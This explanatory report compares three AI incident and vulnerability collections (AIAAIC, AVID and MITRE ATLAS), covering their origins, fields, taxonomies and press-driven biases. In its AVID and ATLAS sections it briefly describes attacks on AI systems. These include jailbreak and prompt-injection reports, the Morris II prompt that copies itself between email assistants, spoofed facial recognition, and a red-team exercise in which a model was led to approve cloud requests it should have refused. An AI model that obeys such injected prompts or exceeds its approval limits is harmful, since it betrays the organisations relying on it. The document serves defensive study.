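# AIAAIC, AVID and MITRE ATLAS: three voluntary collections of AI incidents and vulnerabilities

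## What is a voluntary AI incident collection, and what does the AIAAIC Repository record?

An AI incident collection is a public list of events in which an AI system contributed to harm. Volunteers, researchers and non-profit groups run many of these lists. They gather what journalists, courts and members of the public have disclosed, label each event by type, and publish the results so that others can look for patterns. The best known is the AI Incident Database. Three others, AIAAIC, AVID and MITRE ATLAS, each record something different.

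A front door that opens to its owner's voice can illustrate the basic terms. If the lock cannot tell the owner from a recording, it has a vulnerability, a weakness that someone can exploit. "Flaw" is a broader term for any condition or behaviour that lets a system breach a safety, security or similar policy. It would also cover a setting that stores visitors' conversations against the maker's own privacy rules. If the owner's voice is on a public video, the household has a hazard, a condition that could plausibly lead to harm. If a thief opens the door by playing the video but runs away empty-handed when a neighbour shouts, that is a near miss. If the thief takes the silver, it is an incident.

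Collections differ on what counts as an incident. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, distinguishes incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where it might happen. The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents if something outside the system prevented the harm. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify.

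A voluntary AI incident collection records incidents that no one is required to report to it. Its editors rely on press reports, researchers and public submissions, so they miss any event that none of these sources covers. In official reporting, by contrast, a company notifies a public authority of an incident, usually because a law requires it to. Such duties exist in the EU and California, though *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as narrow and fragmented.

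The AIAAIC Repository lists incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, catalogues how AI models, datasets and systems fail. MITRE ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE Corporation maintains, describes attacks on AI systems step by step.

### Origins and scope

The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private, professional project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open, public-interest resource, according to *AIAAIC Repository*, a page in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, beSpacific's repost of an item by Jeremy Singer-Vine, names the founder as Charlie Pownall, a UK-based adviser on reputation and communications.

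That background probably explains the name, which stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", and much of the scope, since a reputation adviser studies public controversies. AIAAIC's definition of an incident also resembles one from a crisis manual. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes it as a sudden event or trigger "that becomes public" and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". Under this definition, a failure that a company settles quietly is not an incident until it becomes public.

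A controversy need not involve proven harm. Through its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC particularly invites reports of cases that result in demonstrable harm and cases in which a system's real or perceived opacity contributed to a backlash. A city's facial-recognition trial could therefore enter the repository because residents protested at its secrecy, even without evidence of a wrongful arrest.

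The interest in opacity also explains why the repository includes algorithms that few engineers would call AI. Influence's *Getting to grips with AI black boxes* (2021), an article for public-relations professionals, sets out AIAAIC's position that people should know when an AI or algorithmic system is assessing, nudging, instructing or coercing them. If a computer stops someone's benefits, that person has the same complaint whether a programmer wrote the rule or a model learned it from data. The wide scope is also practical, because editors don't have to decide what counts as AI before admitting a case.

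The repository has roughly tripled in size in under five years. Influence reported more than 700 events in August 2021, going back to 2012, and the figure was over 850 in 2022. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) reported more than 1,500 entries in July 2024, based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports. That September, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues. This total of 1,420 is lower than the July figure, so the round numbers are best read as approximate. The latest figure, from *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, March 2026), is over 2,000 incidents.

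Little public information is available about AIAAIC's governance and funding. The OECD catalogue page describes the repository as independent of government and industry, and Influence called AIAAIC non-profit and nonpartisan in 2021. Neither source names a funder or a governing board. Volunteers do part of the work, and by July 2024 AIAAIC also had "Premium" members.

### Submissions, fields and access

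Anyone may propose an entry. Submitters must give an email address and their real name, which AIAAIC keeps confidential, and describe the event, its date, its actual or potential impact and the organisations it affected. They must also say where the event started and where it spread, which again is the kind of detail someone tracking a news story would probably have. They must name the organisations that developed, operated or deployed the system, but naming the system is optional. They must also link to trusted evidence, which can be news coverage, research, court dockets, investigations or audits. AIAAIC then reviews each submission against the criteria in its user guide.

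Each entry in the list that Agarwal and Nene compiled has an identifier, a headline, a type, the dates of release and occurrence, and the countries and sectors involved. It also names the deployer, the developer and the system, and gives the system's technology and purpose. Other fields cover the "media trigger", the issues at stake and transparency, and provide links to a fuller description.

The harm fields fall into two groups. External harms are individual, societal or environmental. Internal harms affect the organisation itself and may be strategic or reputational, operational, financial, or legal and regulatory. Internal harms have little to do with public protection, and their inclusion seems to be left over from the project's original purpose.

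AIAAIC published the main table as a spreadsheet that anyone could copy and filter, under terms that allowed reuse and adaptation. As of July 2024, however, it reserved the impact data and its collections of entries by topic for Premium members. Outside researchers could therefore count entries by country or sector without membership, but needed it to see how AIAAIC had coded the harms and who suffered them. Scholars have generally done their own coding. For instance, *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) developed a classification of privacy and ethical incidents through thematic analysis of AIAAIC entries.

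### The harm taxonomy

By 2023 the repository had become hard to manage with its existing categories, and generative AI was producing harms that did not fit them well. An open call that June drew more than 25 volunteers from universities, Volkswagen's machine-learning laboratory, India's telecommunications department and elsewhere. All took part in a personal capacity, and Abercrombie and colleagues report that no company or government paid for the work.

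The group surveyed about 50 users of the repository, reviewed existing taxonomies and human-rights charters, drafted a taxonomy, and showed it to outside experts. Between February and April 2024, members tested the draft on 39 incidents from the repository, producing over 1,000 annotations in nine rounds. After each round, they looked for disagreements between annotators and reworded the definitions.

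They measured disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement among annotators and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The group expected the average to rise as the definitions improved but never to reach 1.

The result has nine harm types and 69 "specific harms" beneath them.

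| Harm type | What falls under it |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Lost control over one's decisions, identity or output, including impersonation and copyright loss |
| Physical | Injury, death, deteriorating health, damage to property |
| Psychological | Damage to mental health, including addiction, over-reliance and radicalisation |
| Reputational | Defamation, loss of trust |
| Financial and Business | Lost earnings or livelihood, leaked business secrets, monopolisation |
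| Human Rights and Civil Liberties | Discrimination, and loss of privacy, benefits or due process |
| Societal and Cultural | Harm to how societies and communities function, including plagiarism, self-censorship and damage to public health |
| Political and Economic | Manipulation of political beliefs, damage to political institutions and public services |
| Environmental | Damage to the environment that a technology system causes directly or indirectly |

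One incident can carry several labels, and annotators mark each harm as actual or potential. A harm is actual if public sources explicitly state that it has occurred, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. The label therefore depends on what the sources report, and annotators cannot independently check whether the harm took place.

Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The work took hundreds of person-hours and may be hard to sustain. Nobody outside the working group had tested the categories when the paper appeared. The scheme describes harms but not their causes, and the paper warns that categorizing harms can oversimplify them or make a serious one look routine. The group also collected reported events first and then built categories to fit them, a method the paper calls "outside-in", so even if the categories fit the repository well, they may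 not fit harms that never reach the press.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels to tally which groups suffered which harms, based on 816 annotations from March and April 2024. Human-rights harms fell most often on vulnerable groups (40) and users (39), and autonomy harms on users (29) and on artists and other creators (15). The paper then ranks the groups by severity and gives each harm type a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when more of the harm falls on groups near the top of the ranking. It identifies political and physical harms as the priorities.

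The text presents these numbers as counts of incidents, but the underlying data are annotations, and several annotators may have labelled the same event. The dates fall inside the working group's test rounds, which covered only 39 incidents. Vei and Giudici also belonged to the group that wrote the taxonomy, so this is not yet an independent test of it.

### One entry in the scheme

Entry AIAAIC1724 concerns smog from gas turbines at a data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Fields such as the company, the country and the press story that drew attention to the smog are easy to fill, but "technology" and "purpose" are harder because no particular AI function caused it.

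Under the taxonomy, the smog counts as environmental harm, which includes indirect damage. If a source reports that a neighbour's health has worsened, an annotator can add "personal health deterioration", a physical harm. If many neighbours are ill, "damage to public health", a Societal and Cultural harm, also applies. These health harms are actual if an article reports that residents have fallen sick, and potential if it quotes a doctor who expects them to. Two annotators reading different articles could therefore code the same turbines differently.

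Agarwal and Nene argue that the entry does not belong in the repository, because the smog "is not an outcome of any AI application". They make the same objection to AIAAIC1695, on industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre, and doubt whether AIAAIC1561, on a copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over training data, meets the OECD's definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database would probably exclude the smog too, because its editors ask whether the harm would have occurred in much the same way without the AI system, and Atherton and McGregor tell them to leave out stories in which AI is "merely adjacent".

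The OECD's wording supports the objection less than Agarwal and Nene suppose. Vei and colleagues use a definition that closely follows it, covering harm that results "directly or indirectly" from an AI system's development, deployment or malfunction. The definition also names breaches of intellectual property law and damage to the environment. The copyright case fits if the allegation is true, and the smog arguably fits too. Researchers who want to count failures of AI systems still have to remove such entries first, though those studying how the AI industry affects other people would want to keep them.

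### What the fields leave out

The first systematic comparison of such collections was *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022), a conference poster that led to a paper in 2023. It compared the fields of AIAAIC, "Where in the World is AI?" and the AI Incident Database. At the time, AIAAIC recorded little beyond title, year, country, sector, operator, purpose and issues. All three collections tended to record where an incident happened and in what industry, but they recorded little about causes, impacts or responses.

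Turri and Dzombak borrowed a distinction from biology between phenotypical categories, which describe what an observer can see of an incident, and genotypical ones, which describe the underlying factors. For example, two chatbots may give the same bad advice, one because of its training data and the other because of a faulty update. A list that records only the advice will group them together, and a developer won't be able to learn the cause of either from it. Turri and Dzombak argued that a record may need to include the system's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, and a log of changes over time to identify the causes.

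They also noted that no law then compelled anyone to disclose AI incidents, and suggested anonymous submission as a substitute. They based this idea on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, mechanics and other aviation workers have submitted more than a million confidential reports. AIAAIC promises confidentiality but requires a real name and asks for published sources. An engineer with a first-hand account of an unpublicised failure would not have such sources.

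AIAAIC's fields have improved since then. By the time of Agarwal and Nene's review, the repository listed developer and deployer separately and recorded the technology involved. It still had no field for the cause of an incident, its severity, the people affected or the software version.

### Dependence on the press

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) attributes the missing detail to the sources. AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database both draw mainly on news and trade media, and news stories seldom contain enough information for a developer to avoid repeating the mistake. The AI Incident Database has begun inviting developers and deployers to respond, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since then have received a response. AIAAIC's form and field list include no step for a system's operator to confirm or correct an entry. Reviewers can check that a claim has a reputable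 source, which gives some protection against fabrication, but that check won't catch an error that newspapers have copied from one another.

Press coverage also skews which incidents are recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) drew 1,331 incidents involving children from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, and found that all three relied mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that a journalist can report. All 1,331 cases came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contained a child's own account. Incident databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

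For these reasons, the number of entries is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is. Mengesha and colleagues note that a raw count combines at least three quantities: how likely people are to notice and report a harm, how widely the systems are used, and how often each use causes harm. An increase in any of these raises the count, so AIAAIC could have grown from 700 entries to over 2,000 whether AI became more or less harmful per use.

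Entries also vary widely in how many harms they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries summarised warnings and company statistics about large numbers of users.

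AIAAIC's breadth is still useful. Popchanovska and colleagues credit it with capturing harms that technical frameworks miss, especially to people who never used the system. A company's security team, for example, logs attacks on the company's own products but has no reason to log harm to an illustrator whose work went into a training set, or to a family living downwind of a data centre. Richards and colleagues argue that press reports are good evidence of who complained, who answered and who stayed silent. They studied only the AI Incident Database, but they regard its core data as representative of both it and AIAAIC. In that database, incidents in which a large technology company was plainly responsible often drew little or no formal response, while deepfakes by unknown makers led to the strongest demands for new laws.

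Most of the technical evidence about incidents is held outside the AIAAIC Repository. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems but have poor incentives to share some of what they find. An AIAAIC entry on a chatbot's dangerous advice may record the product, the country and the public controversy that followed, but not the model version, prompt or logs that would help an engineer reproduce the fault.

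## What does the AI Vulnerability Database record?

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) supplies some of the engineering detail that AIAAIC's press-based entries lack. A typical record names a model or piece of software, describes a weakness or test result, and links to evidence that an engineer can check. Records seldom show whether anyone was harmed.

### Origins and aims

A small group wrote the first version of the database over the 2022 holiday season and put it online in January 2023, according to AVID's *2023 in review*. One founder, Subho Majumdar, was then a machine-learning scientist at the streaming service Twitch. He has written the main release announcements, and Kotti Sasikanth wrote the first public post about the database, *Hello World!*

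AVID's parent organisation is the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), which became a recognised US non-profit in April 2023. Nathan Butters, a product manager at Salesforce, and Brian Pendleton, an AI security researcher, were founding directors. Carol Anderson, Jekaterina Novikova and Will Pearce led AVID's activities that year.

ARVA's funding is a little easier to trace than AIAAIC's. AVID described itself as a grassroots effort "with no deep pockets backing us", reported a grant from the Brown Institute for Media Innovation, and asked for donations through a platform that publishes them. ARVA also has a link to government, as NIST (2024), the US standards institute, listed it among the first members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium.

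The founders wanted to cover accidents as well as attacks. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* counts as vulnerabilities both weaknesses that an attacker can exploit and "modes of unintentional failures", such as demographic bias or poor training data. By this definition, a voice-operated lock that often fails to recognise women has a vulnerability even if nobody attacks it.

They also wanted evidence that others could reproduce. AVID's *Introduction* describes the database as a bridge between three existing collections: the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. Developers would look up a model's risks before building on it, and regulators would see which organisations caused the most harm.

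The model for all this was the CVE list used in software security, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a shared identifier. In June 2023 ARVA recommended a similar system for AI to a US federal agency. According to Anderson's summary of the submission, *ARVA Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, such a database would need severity scores, a comprehensive taxonomy and an editorial process accountable to outsiders. Researchers would normally tell the company about a problem before making it public, and an adjudicating body would handle cases in which they wanted to publish without warning the company.

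### Reports and vulnerabilities

AVID records vulnerabilities, which are failure modes that recur, and reports, which each document one occurrence of a failure with evidence. AVID's own example is gender bias in bert-base-uncased, an early language model from Google. The bias is a vulnerability, AVID-2022-V001, and each test that measures it is recorded as a report. One test measures bias in how the model completes sentences, and another checks whether it links professions to gender stereotypes.

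AVID's *Database* sorts reports into four types by how much quantitative evidence they contain:

- An issue is a qualitative finding from one example or a handful. AVID gives this label to a report that ChatGPT links papers to the wrong authors.
- An advisory is a qualitative finding from multiple incidents.
- A measurement includes data and a metric.
- A detection is a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical. The two tests of bert-base-uncased are detections.

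### One report, field by field

AVID-2026-R0004 concerns Lunary, a platform that developers use to build and run AI applications.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | Improper authorization in Lunary, with the identifier CVE-2024-10274 |
| Details | In version 1.5.5, users without sufficient privileges could see information such as the names, roles or email addresses of everyone in their organisation |
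| References | Links to the NVD entry, a bug-bounty page and a change in Lunary's code |
| Affected artifacts | Developer and deployer: lunary-ai; type: system |
| AVID categories | Security; software vulnerability; deployment stage |
| CVSS score | 6.5 (medium) |
| CWE entry | CWE-862, missing authorization |
| Report type | Advisory |
| Credits | Blank |
| Date reported | 20 March 2025 |

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates how serious a weakness is on a scale from 0 to 10. An attacker could exploit this one over a network without much difficulty, but would need an account with at least low-level privileges. The potential loss of confidentiality is high, but the attacker could not alter data or shut the system down. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a standard list of the kinds of mistake that cause such problems.

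Nearly all of this comes from other sources. The original CVE record, MITRE's *Improper Authorization in lunary-ai/lunary* (2025), has the same description and publication date. AVID mainly adds its own set of categories. The deployer field repeats the developer's name, although any company that installs Lunary also deploys it. No field records how many organisations ran the faulty version or whether anyone exploited it.

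The report also fits AVID's definitions badly. It describes a weakness in code but no case of anyone exploiting it, so it is hard to see what the "occurrence" is, let alone the multiple incidents that an advisory needs. An earlier version of AVID's import tool turned CVE entries into vulnerability records, which seems to suit them better.

The weakness also has little to do with AI, since any web application could contain the same mistake. A later report on Lunary, AVID-2026-R1631, describes a flaw that let administrators give new members billing permissions that they should not have been able to grant. AVID justifies including this report by saying that Lunary is part of the supply chain of general-purpose AI. AVID requires only that the faulty software be part of an AI system, whereas the AI Incident Database considers whether AI made a difference to the harm.

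### The taxonomy

AVID's own taxonomy gives two views of the same failure. The effect view is for auditors, who assess a system's risks, and has three domains: Security, Ethics and Performance. Each domain has categories and subcategories with their own codes. Lunary's weakness, for example, has the code S0100, "Software Vulnerability".

The lifecycle view is for developers and shows the stage of their work at which a failure arose. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* lists six stages, adapted from a standard description of data-mining projects: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment. An auditor might file a biased hiring model under Ethics, while its developer would want to know that the bias arose during data preparation.

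With its lifecycle view, AVID therefore comes closer to recording causes than most incident collections do. However, the labels are crude. For example, the report places Lunary's missing check at deployment, although it is a programming mistake.

AVID includes deployment among its six stages but has no separate stage for maintaining or retraining a system. Pispa and Halunen, in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (2024), therefore go too far when they object that AVID considers only the development phase and has no place for problems that arise later, such as a sensor that degrades with use. They also find some categories too broad ("environmental safety") and others too narrow ("excessive queries").

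Their own scheme classifies a vulnerability by the phase it affects, the quality it compromises (such as accuracy, fairness or privacy), and how far it takes the system from what its creator intended. The scale for the last has seven steps, from a system that works correctly to one that an attacker directs to act outside its normal limits.

### The 2026 rebuild

In early 2026 AVID narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that many consequential failures now happen in whole systems, including the tools and applications around a model. AVID therefore covers generative models that anyone can download, commercial assistants and programming interfaces, developer tools, and complete applications and agents. It keeps older records as "legacy" entries.

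The release added 277 reports. Some are published CVEs, which AVID took from a security firm's digests and a list devoted to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Others come from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for generative AI, and from automated red-teaming, in which software sends a model prompts designed to make it misbehave. Majumdar describes a last group as crowdsourced, though the contributors named are companies: the security firms Wiz and Mindgard, and The Browser Company.

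AVID's own taxonomy became one of several options. The new taxonomy library uses a common machine-readable format, so an organisation can apply its own categories to the same records. A security team might sort the records by CVSS score or ATLAS technique, and a policy team by legal category.

Software connectors import CVE entries, ATLAS case studies and the results of two testing tools, garak and Inspect AI. Another connector uses an AI agent to turn a single web page into a draft report. According to Majumdar, almost all early submitters found the long form a pain. The announcement contains much less about checking the drafts, and it does not mention the adjudicating body that ARVA recommended in 2023.

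### The disputed definition of a vulnerability

AVID also stopped adding vulnerability records. Majumdar says this is because the community has not agreed on a definition of an AI vulnerability, and AVID wants to help develop one before it resumes.

The 39 legacy records show the difficulty. Several describe attacks on malware detectors, which most security specialists would probably accept as vulnerabilities. Others describe single events, such as the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car, or the security robot that "drowns itself in a fountain". These are incidents under the terms used for other collections, and their records are titled after the accidents, although the weakness behind each accident might be a vulnerability.

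A good reason for a broad definition is that a biased model can harm people for years without an attacker, and a list limited to attacks would leave it out. Pispa and Halunen partly accept this argument, since their scheme also counts unfairness and inaccuracy. But they object to including opacity, and ask what the vulnerability is when a system merely cannot explain its decisions.

Whether one legacy record describes a vulnerability depends on the definition used. The record concerns an Israeli tax authority that used an opaque algorithm to fine a farmer and reportedly refused to explain the amount. The opacity qualifies if a vulnerability is any property of a system that can lead to harm, but it may not if a vulnerability must make the system depart from its creator's intention, because the algorithm could have been working as the authority wished.

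Vulnerability records were meant to link reports of the same failure, as AVID-2022-V001 does for gender bias. Now that AVID has stopped adding them, six models that fail the same test get six separate reports, and users have to work out that the failure recurs.

### What the numbers can show

AVID began with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports, according to Majumdar, in *Introducing AVID v0.1*. By mid-March 2026 the list had grown to about 740 reports, but only 33 of them carry numbers from 2022 to 2025. The other 707 or so carry 2026 numbers, and their titles suggest the following breakdown:

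| Kind of report | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Scans of six models with garak | 510 |
| Published CVEs | 93 |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections, mostly from 0DIN | 66 |
| Other findings about products and services | 30 |
| Benchmark results from Inspect AI | 7 |

AVID's numbering had passed 1,600 by early May. Some numbers are skipped, so this is not an exact count, but the database kept growing after the rebuild. Majumdar had promised a release every one to two weeks. The numbering rose by more than 900 in about seven weeks, which is consistent with that schedule but could also have come from one or two large imports. It is unclear whether regular releases have continued since May.

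As with AIAAIC, this growth is little evidence of whether AI became more dangerous. Garak tests a model with "probes", each designed to provoke a particular failure, such as recommending software packages that do not exist. AVID's tools then convert the scan log into one report for each combination of model and probe. In the March list, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Essential AI's rnj-1 have 88 reports each, because all three went through the same probes. A Mistral model has 71, with none for the eight "web injection" probes, among others. The list does not show whether the model passed those probes or nobody ran them.

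The choice of models also skews the data. Anyone can download the six models that garak scanned. Testing a company's closed system is riskier, and Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues warn in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections* that researchers may lose their accounts or face lawsuits. A developer that releases its model openly may therefore collect more reports than a competitor with a worse, closed product.

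The scans are still useful for AVID's original purpose. Each report names the model and the probe, so another researcher can repeat the test, which is rarely possible with a newspaper story. A company choosing between models could compare their failure rates on the same probe, as long as it ignored the number of reports.

A scan result shows that a model can fail under test conditions, but not that a finished product, which may have extra safeguards, fails in the same way, or that any member of the public has encountered the problem. A few reports come closer to real events, including one about an exposed database that was leaking sensitive information, but a leak does not prove that anyone misused the data. To learn from AVID which companies cause the most harm, regulators would also need to know how many people use each system and what happened to them.

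They would also have to avoid counting the same case twice. AVID's documentation describes a technique for evading Proofpoint's email filter as the first CVE for machine learning, and AVID has its own entry for the case, AVID-2023-V009. AVID can also import ATLAS case studies and entries from the AI Incident Database, so adding up these collections' totals would overstate the number of distinct cases.

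## What do MITRE ATLAS case studies record, and what stays private?

While AVID lists weaknesses in AI systems, MITRE ATLAS describes how attackers exploit them. Its public case studies break attacks into steps so that security teams can look for the same steps in their own systems. MITRE also runs a confidential scheme, AI Incident Sharing, for organisations that want to report an attack or accident without making it public.

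### MITRE and the ATLAS matrix

MITRE runs several federally funded research centres for the US government and operates the CVE list for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (MITRE, 2024), so it has closer ties to government than AIAAIC or AVID's parent, ARVA. However, much of the recent work on ATLAS has come from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which relies on private funding. Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Verizon and about a dozen other organisations have taken part in the Center's Secure AI project, which began in June 2024.

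According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors. It took its present name, Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, in 2021.

The matrix is a table with a column for each tactic, the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack. Each column lists techniques, the methods for reaching that goal. For a burglar, finding out when a house is empty would be a tactic, and watching the driveway or reading the owners' holiday posts would be techniques.

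MITRE took this structure from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers break into ordinary computer systems. Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS come from ATT&CK, and the other two are new. "AI model access" covers how much of a model the attacker can reach, from sending it queries to holding a full copy. "AI attack staging" covers preparations aimed at the model itself, such as practising on a substitute model. An attack on a model often starts with something as ordinary as a stolen password, so *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends using the two catalogues together.

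The focus on attackers limits what ATLAS can include. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) classes it as an "adversary-oriented" source, separate from incident databases, which document who suffered and what the consequences were. If a faulty update makes a hospital's model misread scans, there is no attacker, so the failure does not fit the matrix, however many patients it harms. Microsoft's chatbot Tay qualifies because users deliberately fed it abuse in 2016 and it learned from them.

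Attacks that use AI against ordinary systems fit more naturally in ATT&CK. The October 2026 release described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. But the boundary is not strict, and *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) sets out plans for ATLAS that also cover the malicious use of AI in cyberattacks.

### The Shanghai tax fraud

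One case study that MITRE has used to promote ATLAS concerns two people in Shanghai who deceived the facial recognition system of a government tax platform. They then used a shell company to issue false invoices. A copy of the record on PromptRiskDB, a third-party site, has eight steps under five tactics:

| Tactic, in order | What the attackers wanted at this stage | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Information about people they could impersonate | 1 |
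| Resource development | The accounts and tools for the fraud | 4 |
| AI model access | A way to present false input to the facial recognition model | 1 |
| Initial access | Entry to the tax system under a false identity | 1 |
| Impact | Money from the false invoices | 1 |

Half of the steps are preparation, which a record of the outcome alone would leave out. Another organisation that verifies identities by face can use the list to check whether it would detect each step.

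The case study is less reliable on harm. In a leaflet, MITRE (2023) refers to "losses of over $77 million", and Liaghati and Baker (2024), who led ATLAS and the Center respectively, say in a presentation that the attackers stole that sum from the tax authority. But according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, Shanghai prosecutors gave a similar figure, 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), as the value of the false invoices. Someone who sells a false invoice for a million yuan of goods does not normally receive a million yuan, and the state loses only the tax that the buyer avoids, so the actual loss was probably much smaller than $77 million.

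The error has also spread to AVID (2023), which imported the case study with its claim that the pair managed to "fraudulently collect $77 million". AVID credits the case to a security team at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, so the account does not seem to have come from the tax authority.

Estimates for another case, ShadowRay, are also rough. Attackers spent seven months exploiting a missing access check in Ray, software that spreads AI workloads across many computers. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of the hijacked computing at "almost $1 billion", while Liaghati and Baker's presentation puts it at "over $1 Billion". Security scans had missed the flaw because of a dispute over whether it was a feature or a vulnerability, so the definition problem that led AVID to stop adding vulnerability records can have practical consequences.

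### Attacks and research exercises

ATLAS labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. ShadowRay and the Shanghai fraud are incidents. Morris II is an exercise that demonstrated how a malicious prompt could copy itself between AI email assistants.

Descriptions of ATLAS sometimes fail to distinguish security exercises from criminal attacks. CyberDefenders' guide calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals", yet it opens with an exercise in which Microsoft's own security staff attacked an internal model and got it to approve requests for cloud computing resources that it should have refused. Such exercises can warn defenders before criminals try the same thing, but they are not evidence that anyone was harmed.

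The labels within a case study can mislead too. PromptRiskDB's copy of a case study about an exercise against mobile identity checks lists "Financial Harm" as the last step, although the researchers only "could then have caused" it. The Shanghai case, which was a real fraud, ends with the same label. Anyone counting case studies by this label would therefore count a hypothetical loss together with a real one. AIAAIC's taxonomy avoids this problem by marking each harm as actual or potential.

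In September 2025 MITRE added a maturity rating, which shows how strong the evidence for a technique is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Users can now filter the matrix by these levels, so a security team with limited time can start with methods that criminals already use. But the rating applies to techniques, and a "realized" technique can also appear in an exercise. To find only real attacks, readers have to use the incident label on the case studies.

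Anyone may propose a case study, and MITRE decides whether to accept it. Security companies are prominent contributors. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that MITRE accepted a scenario from the testing team at iProov, which sells identity-verification technology. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, helped MITRE write the techniques on agents. These companies know the attacks well, but they have a commercial interest in publicising threats that their products address.

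### Growth and the 2026 changes

ATLAS had 13 case studies when its website opened, according to release notes by MITRE (2021). The number had reached 33 by September 2025, and *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, gives 42 for that November. The latest available count is 57, which CyberDefenders gives for the release of 27 May 2026. The training body EC-Council also reports 57. MITRE now publishes updates monthly, so the total has probably risen since.

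| Release | Tactics | Techniques (without sub-techniques) | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | 57 |

ATLAS thus gained 24 case studies in eight months, after gaining only 20 in the previous four years. Attacks on AI may well have become more common, but MITRE was also looking harder for them. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the latest phase of Secure AI alone produced more than 20 new case studies.

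MITRE also selects for novelty. It invited reports of "unique" attacks in its 2023 leaflet, and Colter and colleagues present the new case studies as illustrations of novel procedures. Another fraud by a familiar method might therefore never become a case study, so ATLAS is a better guide to what attackers can do than to how often they do it. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks from a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", but 500 is many times the number of case studies ATLAS has ever had, so it cannot be a count of them.

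The move to monthly releases is a large change from 2024, when Liaghati and Baker were asking for contributions to a twice-yearly major update. MITRE has also introduced rapid response reports, which analyse a new threat without waiting for the usual process. The first was probably the investigation of the AI agent OpenClaw, which Sundar (2026) announced in February in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. MITRE's team mapped several OpenClaw incidents onto the matrix and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, the ones that attackers relied on. A defender can stop several attacks by blocking a step they all share.

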